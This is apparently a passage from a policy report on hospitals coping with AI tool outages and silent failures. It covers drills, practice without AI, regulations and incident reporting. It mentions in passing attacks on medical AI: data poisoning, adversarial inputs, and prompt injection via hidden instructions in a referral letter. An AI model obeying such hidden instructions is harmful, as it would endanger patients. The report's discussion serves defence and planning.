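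A useful drill for the head-CT tool would measure how long every affected department takes to hear about an outage and how long a test scan waits before somebody opens it. On a weekday afternoon, with an extra radiologist present, the manager turns the flags off and places an old scan with a known bleed in the worklist under a test name. Once the daytime drill works, the hospital should repeat it at night, because the night shift has fewer people and the plan is most likely to fail then.

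A second version of the drill tests for silent failure. The tool stays on, but the test scan arrives without a flag, and nobody on duty is told. The drill checks whether the radiologist who finds the bleed also reports that the tool missed it. Many would only telephone the emergency department, which would help that patient but wouldn't protect later patients from the same fault.

### Practising with the AI off

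Several groups recommend that clinicians regularly work without AI to keep their skills. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls for periodic "AI-off" practice. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest disabling the AI during either routine work or simulation, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may use their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if the institution lets the underlying ability disappear.

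The idea is sensible, but the best-known evidence for skill loss raises doubts about it. The Polish endoscopists still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, or about 34 each, which is far more practice than any of these recommendations would probably provide. Either regular unaided work failed to prevent a decline in their skills, or there was no decline and the case for special practice is weaker.

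To maintain their skills, clinicians may need to find out what they missed. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp during an ordinary examination usually never learns of it, so extra examinations without AI may maintain a habit without correcting it. In a related experiment with 289 medical students, Cabitza and Vicente told some students after every case whether they and the AI had been right, and showed others only the AI's advice. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reanalyses the data, warns that in the later test without AI, the correct answer to every case of the key type was "positive", so students could score well by becoming more willing to answer "positive". A hospital's own test should therefore include plenty of normal scans.

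When doctors practise working without AI on real patients, some of those patients miss out on its benefit. Pooled trials suggest that AI helps doctors find an adenoma in eight more patients out of every 100. If so, working without it one day in 20 would leave about four patients in every 1,000 with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Most of these adenomas would be small. The loss is close to zero if the tool adds little or the doctors gain nothing from it.

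Radiologists can practice without AI, and without risk to patients, by reading old scans whose diagnoses are known. This takes time, but they get immediate feedback, and the hospital can include the faint bleeds that matter most. Radiologists can also get unaided practice on every case by recording a finding before the software shows the AI's answer. This works better with a tool that marks suspicious areas than with one that reorders the worklist, because a scan's position in the list reveals the AI's answer.

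A triage tool may also erode radiologists' skill at deciding which scan to open first from a few words on a request form, and emergency doctors' habit of phoning when a patient looks bad. Radiologists still get plenty of practice at reading scans because they read every one. Drills help maintain the prioritising and phoning, but practice on old scans does not.

To detect a fall in a radiologist's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need about 200 test scans with a bleed before the fall and another 200 after it. Few radiologists will ever read that many in a test, so the results are better for judging a department than an individual. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, would keep such records from managers entirely, because clinicians who expect to be judged will hide their doubts. Van de Sande and colleagues, however, want hospitals to audit unaided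 performance. Reporting only the department's average would largely satisfy both proposals.

Greengrass's framework is theoretical and concerns diagnostic reasoning more than image reading. It predicts that a little practice should quickly restore a skill that has faded through disuse, but not one that a doctor never acquired. An experienced radiologist might therefore need only a short refresher at the start of a long outage, while a doctor who has always had the AI could need months of teaching, which nobody can arrange during an emergency.

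It is not yet known how well new doctors who train with AI will perform without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials with 3,158 patients, finds that AI helps trainees while it is on and names their later performance without it as the priority for research. Until this is known, a hospital that relies on one radiologist at night could require each new radiologist to pass a test reading old scans without AI before working that shift alone.

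## What regulators and standards require

To receive Medicare payments, US hospitals must rehearse their response to emergencies. They can largely choose which emergencies to rehearse, and the rule does not mention AI. Most of the law on failing medical software applies to manufacturers, who can't decide how many radiologists a hospital has working at night.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | What it says about failure |
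|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Companies applying to market a device that can connect to the internet | Law | Requires security plans and patches, but names no fallback |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Nobody; it is for manufacturers | Advice | Devices should withstand network outages |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Nobody; it is for manufacturers | Draft advice | Covers monitoring and attacks on models |
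| Medicare emergency preparedness conditions | Hospitals that Medicare pays | Law | Requires an emergency plan and regular exercises |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and suppliers that handle their patient data | Law | Requires backups and a plan for recovering data |
| Proposed changes to the HIPAA rule | Nobody yet | Proposal | Would require plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours |
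| SAFER guide on contingency planning, 2025 | Nobody, but hospitals must report that they have assessed themselves against it | Advice | Recommends paper forms, read-only records and staff training |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Companies that supply high-risk AI | Law, but postponed | Requires a safe way to stop; a backup is optional |
| EU medical device regulations | Device manufacturers | Law | Require manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault |
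| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Suppliers of health software, and the organisations that use it | Mandatory NHS standards | Require a written safety case |
| ISO 14971 | Manufacturers that adopt it | Voluntary standard | Covers foreseeable risks, including loss of the device |

### What the FDA expects of manufacturers

Section 524B covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this to include a device whose only connection is a USB port. The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, release patches, list its software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. These duties have applied since 29 March 2023 to new applications, including those to change an older device. Products cleared before then are exempt until they need a new application,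 and they probably include many of the 692 AI algorithms that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023.

The law does not specifically address accidental server failures. The FDA's guidance goes further by making availability one of five security objectives, which it also applies to AI and cloud services. It recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a system can work when it loses contact with the rest, including during long disruptions. A head-CT tool that runs entirely in the cloud would not work at all if a hospital lost its connection, which would be useful for the hospital to know before buying it.

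Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and there are too few staff to watch every patient. An AI service that supplies hundreds of hospitals has the same weakness on a larger scale.

One recommendation comes close to a fallback test. A manufacturer that leaves users to manage a cybersecurity risk should consider running usability tests to check that they can do so. For example, a company that expects radiologists to notice missing results could stop the results during a test and count how many notice. However, this would not show whether a particular hospital has enough staff to cope when results stop.

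The FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance isn't binding, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) says it mandates no specific technical measures. But a company that ignores the guidance still has to convince the FDA's reviewers another way, and inadequate security information in a device's manual can make the device unlawful to sell as labelled.

The January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices still appears to be a draft. An FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list", a group of documents the agency generally finalises only as resources allow. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre plans to finalise it. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October 2026, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the coming fiscal year.

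The draft already seems to be influencing FDA reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about topics such as data poisoning, even for products that do not connect to the internet. According to the law firm, the FDA recommends adversarial training, input checks, cryptographic hashes of the training data and continuous performance monitoring. An accompanying industry report, AAMI CR515:2025, lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices. These measures help prevent or detect an attack, but a hospital still needs its own plan for treating patients after one succeeds. The FDA's most detailed advice on fallback modes is for closed-loop devices.

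ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers accidents as well as attacks. The FDA says this kind of risk management includes the risk of delayed or denied care when a device is unavailable, so a manufacturer can't treat an outage as harmless just because the software gave no wrong answers. ISO 14971 is voluntary, but since 2 February 2026 the FDA's binding quality regulation has incorporated a related standard, ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk.

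ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings to users, which are the weakest protection. For the head-CT tool, these could be a sorting rule that works without the cloud, a "not analysed" label on the worklist, and a sentence in the manual about outages.

### What US hospitals have to plan for

Medicare's conditions of participation require each hospital to assess all the hazards it faces, write an emergency plan and review it at least every two years. The hospital must also have a communication plan and a way to keep medical records available. It must hold two exercises a year, one of which can be a tabletop exercise. A hospital could meet this requirement by rehearsing a flood and a power cut, without ever practising how to work without its AI.

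The HIPAA Security Rule requires backups, a disaster recovery plan and procedures for keeping electronic patient data, including scans and reports, secure during an emergency. It does not cover the speed of diagnosis, so a hospital could comply fully and still have no plan for reading head CTs in a safe order.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals would need written procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours, and would have to test their contingency plans every year. A supplier that handles patient data would have to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating its own contingency plan.

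The 24-hour and 72-hour limits would be useful minimum standards for patient records but are far too long for a triage tool. A bleeding patient can deteriorate within an hour, so a supplier could comply with the 24-hour limit and still warn too late to help that patient. The 72-hour limit also doesn't cover how staff should work in the meantime.

The proposal is not yet law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that the new date is a planning estimate, not a deadline, and that the existing rule still applies. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) cites a source of pressure to act, the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare,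 a US healthcare payments company. The attack caused the largest healthcare data breach in the country's history.

The SAFER guides are the health department's checklists for the safe use of electronic records. The 2025 guide on contingency planning recommends paper forms, a read-only copy of the records, staff training and a way to communicate that works without the computers. From 2026, a Medicare reporting programme requires hospitals to confirm each year that they have assessed themselves against the guides, but they don't have to adopt every recommendation. The contingency planning guide is a good starting point for AI, but it focuses on the loss of the record system.

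### Europe and England

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both faults and attacks. It requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether they arise in the system or in its surroundings. Suppliers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can also comply without a backup if they can show that the system is resilient in some other way.

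The Act is firmer on attacks, requiring suppliers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but hidden instructions in a referral letter could reasonably count as such an input.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These rules would let a radiologist switch off a triage tool she no longer trusts, but they would not ensure that anyone was available to help with the scans that then build up.

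Under the EU AI Act, an AI tool that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. The duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply. The Omnibus, an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. This may still change, because the European Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the part of the Act where most of these duties apply directly.

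The EU's medical device regulations already require manufacturers to take appropriate steps to remove the risk from a single software fault, or reduce it as far as possible. Manufacturers must also state the minimum hardware, network and security that their software needs. If the manual lists a constant internet connection as a requirement, the hospital knows it has to plan for losing one.

England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 divide responsibility more sensibly, with the first covering the supplier and the second covering the organisation that uses the software. The supplier and the organisation must each keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The supplier can explain how its service might stop, and the hospital decides who will telephone the emergency department. The standards also apply to health software that is not a medical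 device. Their main weakness is that a safety case is a written argument, so it can depend on a fallback that nobody has tested.

### One hospital, two AI tools

Suppose a US hospital uses a head-CT triage tool and a language-model scribe that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Both run on the same commercial cloud, which fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

The CT tool is a medical device. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from device law, but not software that analyses medical images (Covington, *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software*, 2026). The scribe probably isn't a device if it only drafts notes. The FDA regulates only a subset of AI in healthcare (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Many documentation tools fall outside its authority and may not come under any federal regulation (Joyce, Economou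 and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026).

| Who must plan? | Head-CT tool | Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, for harm to patients | Yes, under device law | Generally no |
| Supplier, for loss of patient data | Yes, under HIPAA | Yes, under HIPAA |
| Hospital, for emergencies in general | Yes, under Medicare's conditions | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Hospital, for working without this particular tool | No specific federal duty | No specific federal duty |
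| In England | Supplier and hospital both need a safety case | Supplier and hospital both need a safety case |
| In the EU | Device regulations now, AI Act later | Mainly data protection law, unless the scribe counts as a device |

The fourth row shows the most important gap in the US rules, and it affects both tools. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to fill it by writing a substitute workflow for each AI tool before they start using it. They also recommend a searchable list of every AI tool in the hospital, with the name of the person responsible for each. Without such a list, the staff dealing with Monday's outage may not know that the two tools share a cloud provider.

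A visible outage of the scribe is mostly a nuisance. If the scribe saves a doctor three minutes on each of 24 consultations, losing it for the day adds 72 minutes to her work. This becomes a safety problem only if the clinic has already filled the saved time with extra patients.

A silent failure is more worrying. For example, the supplier might switch to a new model that sometimes leaves a drug allergy out of the note. A busy doctor might sign the note without spotting the omission, and another doctor could then prescribe the drug. A device manufacturer would have to consider whether such a model change needed FDA review, but a scribe supplier generally would not. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* warns that AI outside device regulation can have a profound effect on patients.

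The FDA has begun to consider part of this problem. Its August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the general-purpose model underneath a medical product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements and covers only medical devices.

Until the law changes, a hospital's best protection is its contract with the scribe's supplier. The contract could require the supplier to announce model changes in advance, report outages within minutes and state exactly when a fault began. Joyce and colleagues also want suppliers to highlight any new version that could affect patient safety. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

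### Does anybody count AI outages?

No national scheme appears to count AI outages as a separate category. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but they may never hear about a failure in the hospital's own network.

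Suppose the CT tool stops for three hours and one patient with a bleed gets worse while waiting. The case reaches the official figures only if someone realises that the missing flag contributed. If the other 23 patients scanned during the outage are unharmed, they will not appear in the figures, so nobody can calculate how often an outage harms someone.

The reporting network that ECRI opened to AI errors in August 2026 is free, confidential and voluntary. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. It wants to hear about malfunctions and near misses as well as wrong answers, so a hospital could report an outage. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is.

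ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though people in these roles are the most likely to receive reports of such outputs. Eleven people (about 9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be representative.

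Better incident categories would help. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to add AI to their incident reporting systems. Joyce and colleagues describe an AI flag that Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added to its ordinary safety reports. When somebody ticks it, a clinician who knows about AI joins the review. Dashboards then track the number and severity of problems for each tool and site.

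A flag still works only if the reporter knows that AI was involved, and Joyce and colleagues note that patients often can't tell. Outages are easier to count automatically. The American College of Radiology already collects performance data from some imaging AI through an automated registry. Participating hospitals could in principle also send the start and end of each outage, the number of scans affected and the time until somebody read them. Those data would give researchers most of what they need to study delays.

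In the EU, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires many hospitals to report incidents that seriously disrupt their services, including outages. A major AI outage could qualify, but a triage tool that stopped unnoticed overnight probably would not.

### Should hospitals have to test their fallbacks?

The argument for compulsory tests is that written plans worked poorly in the outages Larsen and colleagues examined. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* also warns about insufficient planning for system outages. A test can show that the backup needs the same login as the main system, or that nobody on the night shift knows whom to call.

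Hospitals' incentives are another reason for a rule. A hospital that cuts its night-time cover saves money every night, while its patients bear most of the risk of an outage. Managers may believe that the fallback would work, and they have little reason to test it.

The strongest argument against regular fallback tests is the staff time they take. If a small hospital had 12 AI tools and tested each twice a year, with four people spending two hours on each test, it would need 192 staff hours a year. The only radiologist on site might have to leave real scans waiting during a test. Joyce and colleagues worry about an "AI divide", in which poorer hospitals lack the staff and expertise to use AI safely. If the tests led such a hospital to give up a useful tool, its patients could be worse off than if it had kept the tool with an untested fallback.

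Compulsory tests can also become a formality. A hospital could pass easily by holding its drill on a quiet afternoon with extra staff, and learn nothing about how it would cope with an outage at 4 a.m. No study has shown that drills improve care during a real AI outage, so a regulator would be imposing a definite burden for a plausible but unmeasured benefit.

A narrower rule could apply only to tools whose loss would endanger patients before extra staff could arrive. If two of the small hospital's 12 tools met this description, testing would take 32 hours a year instead of 192, and the hospital could use one of its existing Medicare exercises for part of the testing. The supplier could provide a safe way to switch the tool off and old scans with known answers. A page of instructions would probably be enough for the scribe.

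The hospital would state the longest acceptable delay in reading a scan that shows a bleed, then show that it could meet this limit at night without the AI. Someone independent would have to decide which tools the rule covered, because a hospital that had cut its night staffing would have a financial reason to call its triage tool optional.
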